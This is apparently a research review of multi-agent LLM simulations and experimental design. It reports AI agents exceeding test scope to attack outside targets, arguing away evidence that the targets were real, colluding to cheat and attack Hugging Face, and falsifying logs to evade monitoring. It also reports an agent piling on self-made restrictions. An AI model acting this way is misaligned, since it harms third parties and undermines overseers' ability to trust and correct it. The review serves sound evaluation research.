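The wording of the prompts can't by itself explain the differences between models, because all five towns used the same role descriptions, rules and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same invitations to violence as Gemini 3 Flash, yet its town had no crimes and Gemini's had hundreds. The wording can still explain why violence was an option and why agents benefited from it.

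The prompts differed in one line, which tells each agent what model it runs on. This could lead a model to act according to its reputation, but nobody has tested whether the line has any effect.

The differences between towns may still depend on the shared wording, because models can differ in how literally they take a role. If Gemini takes "manufacture conflict" as an order to start fights, while Claude takes it as a call for vigorous debate, removing the phrase would shrink the gap between their towns. Akkil and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a high crime count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment. The PIMMUR auditors sensibly hold that giving most agents selfish personalities spoils a general study of public-goods games, but is fine if the question is how selfish players behave. By that rule, the five towns are a fair test of how four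 models handle roles that call for conflict. Testing whether the same models would turn violent without such roles would require a control town with neutral ones.

The argument from constant wording also applies to many results from simple games. GPT-OSS-20B could presumably recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma as easily with 2 past rounds in its prompt as with 80. Recognising the game may have affected how much the model cooperated overall, but it doesn't explain why cooperation fell so sharply as the history grew.

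### Does it matter if an agent thinks the world is simulated?

An agent may conclude that its surroundings are artificial without knowing what the researchers want to find out. It might then behave worse because it reasons that nobody can get hurt. If it also suspects that someone is grading its conduct, it might behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures simulation awareness separately from evaluation awareness (suspecting a test of the model's conduct).

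In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into software maintained by someone who had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August, AISI could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

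Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode with simulated responses, so that no action reached the real internet. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the agent's summary of past events, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The agent continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet with about four additions, when they asked it directly, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack had far more effect, although 3 of 25 runs still ended in an attack.

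A model told that somebody is real may not believe it. Mythos 5 often argued the evidence away. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in any of the models supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, because the model seems to favour whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. If they are right, the plan to attack partly produced the stated belief in a simulation, so that belief can't fully explain the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

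The reverse mistake has also happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. The false prompt makes their mistake more understandable, but the bias was in the same direction.

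Other models don't show a simple link between simulation awareness and misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, although it stated in fewer than 10% that its tool results were fabricated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated this in 89% of runs and attempted an attack in 32%. A separate report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another. It sometimes attacked a target after describing it as probably real. The report does not establish how much simulation awareness contributed to Astra's attacks.

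Models seem to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs but identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. This gap also matters for the PIMMUR audit, whose figure of 65.2% comes from asking models directly. Many agents that could name an experiment when asked may never think of it while taking part. But an agent could also follow a familiar script without mentioning it, so counting explicit mentions can miss some of the effect.

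The most direct evidence that wording matters in shared worlds comes from Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, where GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt described it as a player in a simulation game. But there were few trials, and the word "game" may have suggested fair play.

Researchers can remove some of the clues that reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents looking after a crew in a simulated habitat. Early versions of the agents worked out that the habitat was simulated, partly because its clock started at zero and two successive readings could show the same time. After the researchers fixed such faults, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in the reports from only three of 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of those three. The researchers acknowledge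 that the wording of the reports does not show whether the agents took the habitat to be real.

A word count can also overstate how often agents suspect they are in a simulation. The coding rules in *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, distinguish a remark such as "This is a constructed simulation" from an agent's ordinary use of "the scenario" for its Monday morning tasks. A keyword search would count both as suspicion.

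In Emergence World, the prompt describes the town as "an agent civilization", and the residents have version numbers in their names. None of the eleven indicators on Akkil and colleagues' scorecard measures how often agents treated the town as fiction. If Gemini agents treated a burning library as fiction more readily than Claude agents did, that could explain some of the difference in arson.

### Claims about people and claims about agents

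*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, if the group needn't resemble a human one, and gives Sugarscape as an example of this tradition. But it also cites Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape-style world as an experiment that models can easily recognise. The boundary is therefore less clear than the exemption suggests.

Applying the criteria one by one makes more sense. Realism doesn't matter for a claim about AI agents, because there is no reason to compare them with people. Profile can even be misleading, because ten identical copies of a model represent a village poorly but represent a company that runs ten copies of one model well. Minimal-Control still applies to claims about either people or AI agents, because an instruction to start conflicts undermines any claim that conflict arose without one.

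It is harder to say when unawareness matters. When researchers use a model to imitate people, its knowledge of the literature contaminates the results, although economics students also play some games differently from other people. When researchers study the model itself, that knowledge is part of what they are studying, and the model will still have it when a company uses it. But the company's tasks may lack the cues that let the model recognise a game. An agent that contributes generously because it has recognised a public-goods game may not do so when the same conflict of interest arises over a shared computing budget.

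## How should a run be designed to show what caused a change?

Keeping the wording of the prompts fixed rules out one explanation for a change in behaviour, but an experiment also has to account for others, such as a different role, a provocation or chance. For example, Emergence World raises the question of whether the other agents around an agent affect how well its model follows the rules. The published runs aren't enough to tell, because each role in the mixed town ran on only one model, and the agents there faced different events as well as different neighbours.

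### An experiment on company

Suppose a researcher builds a town of ten agents where stealing is against the rules but technically possible. One of them, the observed agent, starts every run with an empty memory and the same role, home and credits, and its prompt doesn't name the model it runs on. The researcher varies only whether the observed agent runs on model A or model B and who its nine companions are.

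| The nine companions | What the observed agent meets |
|---|---|
| Live agents on the same model | Copies of itself |
| Live agents on the other model | Mixed company |
| Scripted agents that keep every rule | Honest company that never reacts |
| Scripted agents that steal only from one another | A bad example |
| Scripted agents that also steal from the observed agent | A bad example and a grievance |

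The design pairs each model with each kind of company, which makes ten conditions. Scripted companions follow a fixed list of moves, which the program carries out without calling a model. They act the same way whichever model they face, so a lasting difference between models A and B in the same scripted company must come from the models. Live companions respond to what the observed agent does, so model A's town would soon differ from model B's.

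The two groups of scripted thieves make it possible to distinguish normative drift from retaliation, which Kade's thefts in the mixed town did not. If an agent picks up its neighbours' norms, it should steal more when they rob only one another than when they are honest, whereas if it is just retaliating, it should steal more only when they rob it, and mostly from the culprits.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) used scripted companions in a public-goods game. In each group of ten, none, one or two of the members were programs that contributed all their wealth to the pool every round, and the researchers left these programs out of the analysis. Nine neighbours with scripted lines may reveal that the town is artificial, so the design above keeps live companions too. *The Troy Moment* (2026) also combines the two approaches. Its agents face an impossible task and read planted information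 about what their peers did. In a further experiment, teams of three live agents share files and a message board.

The control agents should also take as many turns as the agents they are compared with. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of a Qwen model a personality test before and after 30 rounds of talk about how to divide a budget. In their two scenarios, the answers shifted by 1.68 and 1.63 points, summed over five traits. Copies with the same briefing and no conversation shifted by 0.76 and 0.71. Agents that spent the same number of model calls writing to themselves shifted by 1.45 and 1.43, so about three quarters of the increase over the copies with no conversation occurred without any contact between agents. The rest of the increase wasn't statistically significant. The theft experiment meets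 this requirement by using honest scripted companions as the control, because the observed agent takes as many turns with them as with any other companions.

The researcher then prepares ten starting layouts, runs each once in every condition and randomizes the order of the 100 runs. An awkward layout then affects all conditions alike, and the random order makes it unlikely that a model update the vendor makes without notice will affect only one condition. Agents get enough energy to survive the whole run, because a dead agent can't steal. The rest of the prompt stays identical, because adding one sentence was enough to raise cheating in Vaid's experiments.

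For each model, the main result is a subtraction:

*effect of a bad example = average thefts among scripted thieves − average thefts among honest scripted agents*

The thieves here are those who rob only one another. If the effect is four thefts for model A and none for model B, this difference is the interaction from the earlier calculation of variance shares.

### Why the run is the unit to count

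Each run of this experiment yields one observation, the number of thefts by the observed agent. A hundred runs give a hundred observations, ten per condition, even if the agents take 50,000 actions. Actions within a run depend on one another. Kade's three violations, for example, all came from one quarrel, so treating them as three independent events would understate the uncertainty.

Statisticians call treating repeated observations of one run as independent samples pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one wireless network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends summarising each run by one number and doing all further statistics on those numbers.

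Agents in the same world aren't independent either. Suppose the researcher recorded thefts by all *m* agents in a run. If *ρ* is the correlation between agents in the same run, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones, then

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

*effective number of agents = m / design effect*

For ten agents with a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten carry as much information as 1.8 independent agents. Adding more agents with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here. Even a thousand agents would carry less information than two independent ones.

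Correlations this high can occur when one model answers the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of agents that talk before they answer. It allows the correlation to fall as a team grows, so a correlation measured among ten agents may be wrong for fifty.

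Zheng and colleagues found much weaker correlations in their groups of eight, between −0.08 and 0.13. At the highest correlation, 40 agents provided as much information as 21 independent ones. They conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation. That is good advice, but these estimates don't support it very well, because the highest correlation came from groups whose members had never interacted, and the two sets of interacting groups had correlations of −0.08 and 0.03. The estimates are also rough because they come from only five to eight runs. A better reason to follow the advice is that agents in one world share a history, and a researcher can't know beforehand how strongly correlated that will make their results.

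### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the observed agent steals more in each of three runs with thieves than in any of three runs with honest companions. If the companions made no difference, the labels on the six runs would be arbitrary. There are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the runs this completely, one in each direction, so chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is the lowest figure three runs against three can give under this test, and the usual threshold is 5%. With five runs on each side, there are 252 splits and the lowest figure is 0.8%.

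Liu and colleagues' memory experiments had three repeats per combination, so no single comparison between two history lengths could pass this test, however wide the gap. They rely instead on the same decline appearing in many models and games. *Social Catalysts* has a similar limitation. It used 972 language-model agents, but its figures are consistent with only 108 groups, three for each of the 36 combinations of model and rules.

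Researchers often report that every run of a world ended the same way. If an outcome has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it in all *n* independent runs is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lowest probability that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

*lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)*

If every run produces the same outcome, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on that outcome's probability is 5% after one run, 55% after five and 74% after ten. It takes about 30 runs with the same outcome to reach 90%. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulated technology forum 30 times, with a different random seed each time.

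All ten agents survived in the one run that Akkil and colleagues report for the Claude town. That run alone rules out only survival probabilities below 5%. If the repeat runs they mention ended the same way and brought the total to five, the limit would rise to 55%.

The formula works only if researchers define beforehand what counts as the same outcome. Akkil and colleagues chose their towns' labels themselves from a list of definitions. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they defined as requiring an intact population, even though all ten agents had died. Their definition of collapse, fewer than half of the agents still operating, fits both that town and the mixed town, which had three survivors. Labels this loose can make different endings look alike. A criterion such as "at least eight agents alive on day 15" avoids this problem because it doesn't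 depend on interpretation.

Repetition also shows which results to trust. When Alisch and colleagues ran their 50-agent world ten times from the same start, 32 of 37 measures of the whole world were stable from run to run. The five unstable measures included how strongly agents preferred contacts from their own region. A single run would not have shown which measures were unstable.

### Restarting a saved world

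Two fresh runs soon diverge for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) avoids this by freezing the first part of a run and continuing it in three versions: one intact, one with a single component broken, and one with that component broken and then restored. If the restored version behaves like the intact one, tampering itself probably didn't cause the change seen in the broken version.

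A restart has to restore the agents' memories as well as their positions. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), the program replays every stored action up to the chosen step and puts the events back into the agents' memories before it changes anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a stricter check for a single tool-using agent. The program repeats each recorded action and confirms that the result matches the record byte for byte. Then it replaces one action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also restarts from the same point with the original action.

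The placebo matters because a model's behavior can vary even when nothing has been changed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had agents play 30 games of Werewolf, in which seven players try to find the two werewolves among them. They then replayed single days from saved states 4,335 times, changing how simply or politely one player's lines were worded. In control replays with the original wording, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the first game, even with the temperature set to zero. Without those controls, these differences would have looked like effects of wording.

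Making a player's vocabulary richer or poorer changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the experiment's 15 comparisons. Li and colleagues also treat the game as the unit of analysis, because the hundreds of replays come from only 30 games. Their checks on the rewriting suggest that changing just one thing can be difficult. When a model rewrote lines as indirect hints, two reviewers agreed that the meaning was preserved in only one of 13 cases.

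To settle the argument about Kade, the researcher could restart the mixed town from the moment before Kade's threat on day 10, running it 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the record edited to name a different arsonist. If Kade robbed the newly named agent instead of Flora in the second set, retaliation would explain the thefts. The result would still come from one history, so the researcher would need to test similar moments from other runs before drawing a conclusion about Claude.

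A run that uses live news can't be restarted exactly, because the news will be different on the day of the second attempt. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same weather and news schedules, and their platform lets researchers switch the live feeds off. As a compromise, researchers could replay a recorded feed, so that agents would still have news to react to and the news would be the same in every run. The agents' open internet searches would also have to be disabled or answered from a saved copy.

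### Swapping the model or the memory

Replacing the model behind one agent halfway through a run looks like a clean way to isolate the model. It isn't, because the new model reads a history that the old one wrote. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this with agents that worked alone on series of shopping, travel and search tasks. They measured how far a replacement moved towards its predecessor's habits:

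*shift = (v − own) / (predecessor − own)*

Here *v* is a measurable habit of the replacement after the swap, such as the number of words in a search query. The other two terms are the same measurement for each model when it works from its own history throughout. A shift of 0 means the replacement kept its own habit, and 1 means it fully adopted its predecessor's.

Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions its budget and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When it inherited the smaller model's shopping history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. When the smaller model inherited the larger model's history, it wrote more detailed queries and scored about 35 percentage points higher at shopping than with its own. Whether the tasks in the inherited history had succeeded or failed explained only part of such changes.

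So if a Grok agent takes over from a Claude agent on day five and behaves well, the credit may belong to Claude's notes. The remedy is to cross the two factors again:

| | Model A continues | Model B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **History written by A** | No swap | Swap |
| **History written by B** | Swap | No swap |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the current model, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the history. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests stored memories in the same way, separating the model that writes them from the model that reads them. Choi and colleagues also replaced the history with a summary, which reduced the inherited habits but removed useful information. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from the larger Qwen model, its average score was 28.6 with the full history and 14.7 with a summary.

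Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories between two agents on the same model, which is a cleaner test of memory's effect because the weights never change. Liu and colleagues replaced the remembered events with invented ones. This gives the researcher even more control, since they decide exactly what the agent remembers.

### Counting lies

A well-designed comparison still fails if the behavior being compared is miscounted. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read every logged action and flag possible deception, then checked the flags against the credit ledger and other records.

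| Town | Confirmed lies | Not deception | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Claude | 18, plus 11 declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Raw flag counts can't be used to compare the towns, even roughly, because the share of flags confirmed by the records differed too much between them. The Gemini town had twice as many flags as the Grok town but only one more confirmed lie.

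The classifier also tended to mistake agents' truthful reports of theft or fire for lies. More crime leads to more such reports, so a researcher who relied on the flags could conclude that lying rises with crime when only crime has risen. In the experiment on company, this error would be largest among the thieves, where it would distort the results most.

Counting every repetition of a claim also inflates the figures. All 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The classifier also missed some lies, so the number of confirmed lies is a minimum. It received at most 300 characters of detail per action, and when a batch of 50 actions failed to process, the program recorded all of them as innocent.

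Records can settle whether a claim is true because they don't depend on how anyone interprets it. If an agent tells its neighbours it has no credits, the ledger shows whether that is true. *The Troy Moment* likewise counts rule-breaking from logged tool calls and from digital fingerprints that show whether an agent changed a protected file, rather than from the agent's own account of what it did.

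For the theft experiment, the main outcome should be completed thefts in the program's log, with failed attempts listed separately. Mixing the two can produce different totals, as in Emergence World's two crime totals for the mixed town. A classifier can still help find statements worth checking, but even a careful audit should be rechecked. Akkil and colleagues count 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town but attribute ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, a total of 13.

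### Cost, versions and open records

Using scripted companions takes little computing. Of the 100 runs in the theft experiment, 60 use scripts and need a model for only one agent each, while the 40 live runs need one for all ten. The scripted runs therefore account for 60 of 460 model-driven agents, or 13%. Zheng and colleagues needed about 90 hours of processor time on high-end chips for their 56 main runs. Alisch and colleagues used 32 such chips for their ten worlds of 50 agents.

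Long runs are slow to repeat. Emergence World's clock keeps real time, so a hundred 15-day runs would take more than four years if done one after another. Short runs are quicker but can miss slow developments, such as a quarrel that becomes serious on day 10. With a limited budget, it is sensible to run a few worlds for a long time, save their states often, and restart from the moments that look interesting.

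Models that a vendor hosts can change or disappear before anyone repeats the experiment. Zheng and colleagues found that their DeepSeek runs with conversation had a different version label from the runs without it, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. A difference between those runs could therefore come from the model instead of the conversation. Akkil and colleagues promise to name the closest successor when a vendor retires one of their models, but a successor has different weights, so a new run would test a different model. Researchers who use open models can keep a copy of the weights so that the same model can be run again.

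Preregistration means publishing, before the experiment starts, the main comparison, the outcome measure, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding any. Vaid did something close to this for all 17 experiments. Zheng and colleagues fixed the design of their solitary control in advance but didn't register the personality test as their main outcome. The choice of main outcome matters because their two other measures of behaviour showed an effect of conversation in only one of the two scenarios.

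Releasing logs lets outsiders check a study's counts. Akkil and colleagues released the logs of the runs they reported, one representative run per town, along with the prompts and settings. Someone could use the logs to find out whether Flora lit 28 fires or 56, but not to check that the other runs ended similarly.

Ikhos is a world shared by four models from four companies. In May 2026, before the first full 30-day cycle and before there were any results, its builder described the design on a public forum and asked readers to find faults. In the post, the builder committed to drawing no conclusions about the agents from any cycle in which more than 30% of the explanations for what happened point to the software rather than the agents. The builder changes the software only during the two-day breaks between cycles, except for urgent repairs, which are logged.

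The builder also disclosed weaknesses. Anthropic models run the referee, one of the four residents and several of the observers, and models may judge related models leniently. One of those observers sorts the explanations, so the 30% rule depends on a model's judgement. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so it probably received less criticism.

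Ikhos has no tools for destruction, so its prompts can't invite arson as Emergence World's do. But if an agent has no way to steal, a run can't show whether it would choose not to. Each company has only one resident, and there is no second world for comparison. If one resident turns out to be more generous than the rest, the cause could be its model, its early encounters or luck. Starting several copies of the world from the same state, with a different model behind that one resident in half of them, would help separate these causes.

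## What do the simulations say about agents in real use?

Nobody can restart a real workplace from a saved state and swap the model behind one agent, so cases in which agents shared a real environment are weak evidence about causes. They can still show whether behavior found in a simulation also happens outside one, and what the simulation left out.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a UK non-profit, has run a group of agents called the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, an outside observer. Each agent runs on a different model and has its own computer, email account and internet access, and all share a group chat. The staff set a new goal every week or so, such as selling merchandise or reducing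 global poverty, and seldom intervene after that.

Agents in the AI Village write their own persistent memory. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after about 40 actions, the program prompts an agent to note what it wants to keep, then starts a new session with the updated notes in the prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent that doesn't mention its Twitter account in them may never use the account again.

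Kozobarich found that this rewriting tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts about them. During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks which benefits people can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful and wrote in memory that all later messages should mention it. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

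An agent's notes can also make it habitually cautious. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, an article by the project's team, describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna that filled its memory with rules against bothering or messaging anyone, even though its goal at the time was to contact other AI agents. Alisch and colleagues had suggested, without testing it, that an instruction in an agent's persona might weaken as its notes build up. Luna's notes did work against its instructions, but they made it more restrained than the staff had asked it to be.

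The best evidence that such a habit depends on text comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that had been convinced for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. In June 2026, the staff asked all the other agents to help it. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the agent ran network tests that disproved the idea and withdrew it, all in one afternoon. Its weights hadn't changed, so the belief wasn't fixed in them. But the model may be prone to such beliefs. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the same agent had published a plea for help from a "trapped AI" the year before, and that the staff had to fix its computer and persuade it to change its mind.

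Human corrections don't always work so well. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When the staff told them so, they took the correction as gaslighting, and one agent later recorded this as the moment they chose to trust their shared experience over official statements. Their logs did show a day of searching and discussion, but that wasn't evidence that the document existed.

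None of this separates the effect of memory from that of the model, because nearly every model in the Village runs only once. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in two different harnesses for four months. Binksmith's team noticed no major difference in ability between the two agents, but they may still have formed different habits. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Binksmith compares the project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study. The Village is most useful for this kind of observation, which can suggest experiments like the memory swaps that Alisch and colleagues ran.

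### A month of personal agents in California

In the AI Village, agents work on goals that staff set for the group. At Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, each agent worked for one person. From 30 May to 27 June 2026, residents could claim an agent that read the village calendar, recommended events and negotiated introductions with other residents' agents. The organisers' own account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, counts 239 agents.

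| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wishes that residents told their agents, such as finding a collaborator | 505 |
| Possible connections the system found | 9,688 |
| Introductions it suggested to residents | 572 |
| Introductions that both people accepted | 147 |

An accepted introduction means the two people started chatting. The summary of Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes these introductions as 147 face-to-face meetings, which the organisers' figures don't support.

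The agents negotiated before the system suggested an introduction, and both sides had to give a reason to continue. Residents then accepted only 26% of the suggestions, so a simulation that stopped when the agents agreed would have counted almost four times as many successes. In successful cases, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time from the system finding a match to both people accepting it was 20 hours. Some residents already had too many promising conversations to fit in, so a good suggestion could fail for lack of time.

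The agents also used up a shared supply of credits. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can each serve their own user well and still cause trouble for the group. This resembles the simulated lakes, where several agents fished from one stock, but the cause may be different. Piatti and colleagues told their agents how many fish were left and let them discuss their catches. The organisers don't say in their account whether the village's agents could see the balance, so the agents may have had no way to know they should hold back.

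Residents also created 82 AI personas that divided $10,000 of community money among proposals, including 3D-printer filament and a study of trauma imaging. The residents didn't confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. A personal agent can vote unwisely, and it can also misrepresent the person it votes for. Simulations like Emergence World can't measure the second kind of error because their agents don't represent people.

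### The attack on Hugging Face

The third case began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks, each in its own isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a software service they all used. Over several days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

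These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the evaluation group METR. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Nearly all the attackers were trying to find out how the test was scored, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task and a few held back.

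The case closely resembles Vaid's programming experiments, in which agents that couldn't pass honestly copied cheats from a shared record. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. That is close to the 94% of Vaid's live team members who cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Both figures have the same weakness, because nobody assigned which agents saw the bad example.

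Rehm's votes on exile also resemble what happened on OpenAI's message board. In Rehm's votes, a note about duty to the community made agents much more willing to accept their own exile, but mainly when fish were scarce. On the message board, some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. They sought agents that had little computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One such agent hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were poor and many others would benefit. In both cases, an appeal to the group seems to work best on an agent with little to lose, although METR's examples are anecdotes, not a comparison.

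The agent that started the board also gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then directed much of the cheating research. Choi and colleagues found that a model can take up habits from a history that another model wrote. But these two agents had the same task and saw the same board, so we can't tell from their similar conduct how much the notes contributed.

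The incident doesn't test other findings from simulated worlds. It gives little evidence about mixed populations, because 95% of the agents ran on one model. No agent had to find food, and the investigators didn't vary how much history agents could see. They also couldn't rerun the episode with one thing changed, because OpenAI had shut down the main model and blocked access to it. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised this restriction, the short period under investigation and OpenAI's power to remove non-public information. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

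The AI Village offers an informal comparison. Its team had also seen agents appoint themselves leaders, divide up work and accept dubious instructions from one another. But its agents hadn't resorted to desperate measures when given goals that the team considers impossible, such as reducing global poverty and suffering. The team suggests that this is because nobody rewards or selects them for success. The goals also differ, since an agent can always report some progress against poverty, as the Heifer episode shows, whereas a hacking task ends in a pass or a fail. The team admits that it chose its examples with hindsight, to fit what had happened at OpenAI.

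### What differs outside a simulation

| | Most simulated worlds | AI Village | California village | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an error can damage | The simulated world | Real inboxes, websites and reputations | Residents' time, money and privacy | Other organisations' systems |
| Whom an agent works for | Nobody, or itself | The project's staff | One resident | The company running the test |
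| Main goal | To survive or earn points | A new project every week or so | The resident's requests | To pass a hacking task |
| Human control | Researchers read a log afterwards | Staff watch, and approve messages to strangers | Residents accept or refuse introductions | Failed to detect the attack as it happened |

The difference in goals may matter less than it seems, because agents can commit serious misconduct without any threat to their survival. Many simulated agents behave badly when threatened with starvation, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company without facing such a threat. A task that can't be done as instructed may be enough to cause misconduct, particularly when other agents offer a way around it.

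Real consequences don't reliably restrain agents either. The Hugging Face case suggests this, as does the UK AI Security Institute's replay, in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a maintainer however often the prompt said that the person was real. This makes misconduct in a simulation harder to dismiss, but the simulated rates may still not match those in real use, where the wording, tools and incentives will be different.

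Model strength is the difference existing experiments cover least. Most published simulations used small or low-cost models. The strongest models of late 2026 do appear in some shared settings. For example, a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft, but that tested ability more than conduct. The AI Village includes Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, each in a single long run.

The Village's history suggests that as models get stronger, their behavior changes in kind as well as in amount. Its early agents rarely contacted people and were bad at it when they tried. By autumn 2025 the agents could contact people unprompted, and that winter the staff had to write rules against unwanted messages. The GPT-5.6 agents were then stricter than the rules required. A measurement of unwanted messages in any one of these periods would have been a poor forecast for the next.

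The rule about messages also shows how limited human control can be. Agents must request approval before they contact strangers, and the staff refuse if the message wouldn't be of much value to the recipient. As Binksmith describes it, the agent is then only prompted not to send the message. Its email account still works, so the refusal doesn't block it from sending the message.

Monitoring is harder outside a simulation because agents may be able to tamper with the records. In Emergence World, the credit ledger shows whether an agent lied about its credits. OpenAI's agents developed a way to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was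 happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Reading the records afterwards was also difficult. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model's analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it described, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The classifier in Emergence World tended to make the opposite error, mistaking honest reports of crime for lies.

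### Should safety tests cover whole systems?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should assess the deployed system as a whole, meaning the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. Safety certification would then have to cover a particular combination of models, tools, memory and communication channels. A model that passed its tests on its own wouldn't automatically be approved for use in a group.

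Akkil and colleagues argue that training and filters can make harmful behaviour less likely but can't rule it out, so a model's good behaviour in short tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour over weeks of unforeseen inputs. They also found that the same models behaved differently in the mixed town than in their own towns. This evidence is weak, because each model played all ten roles in its own town but only two or three of them in the mixed town, and they report only one run per town. Vaid's experiments support the argument much better, because adding one accepted cheat to a shared record more than doubled cheating in three models.

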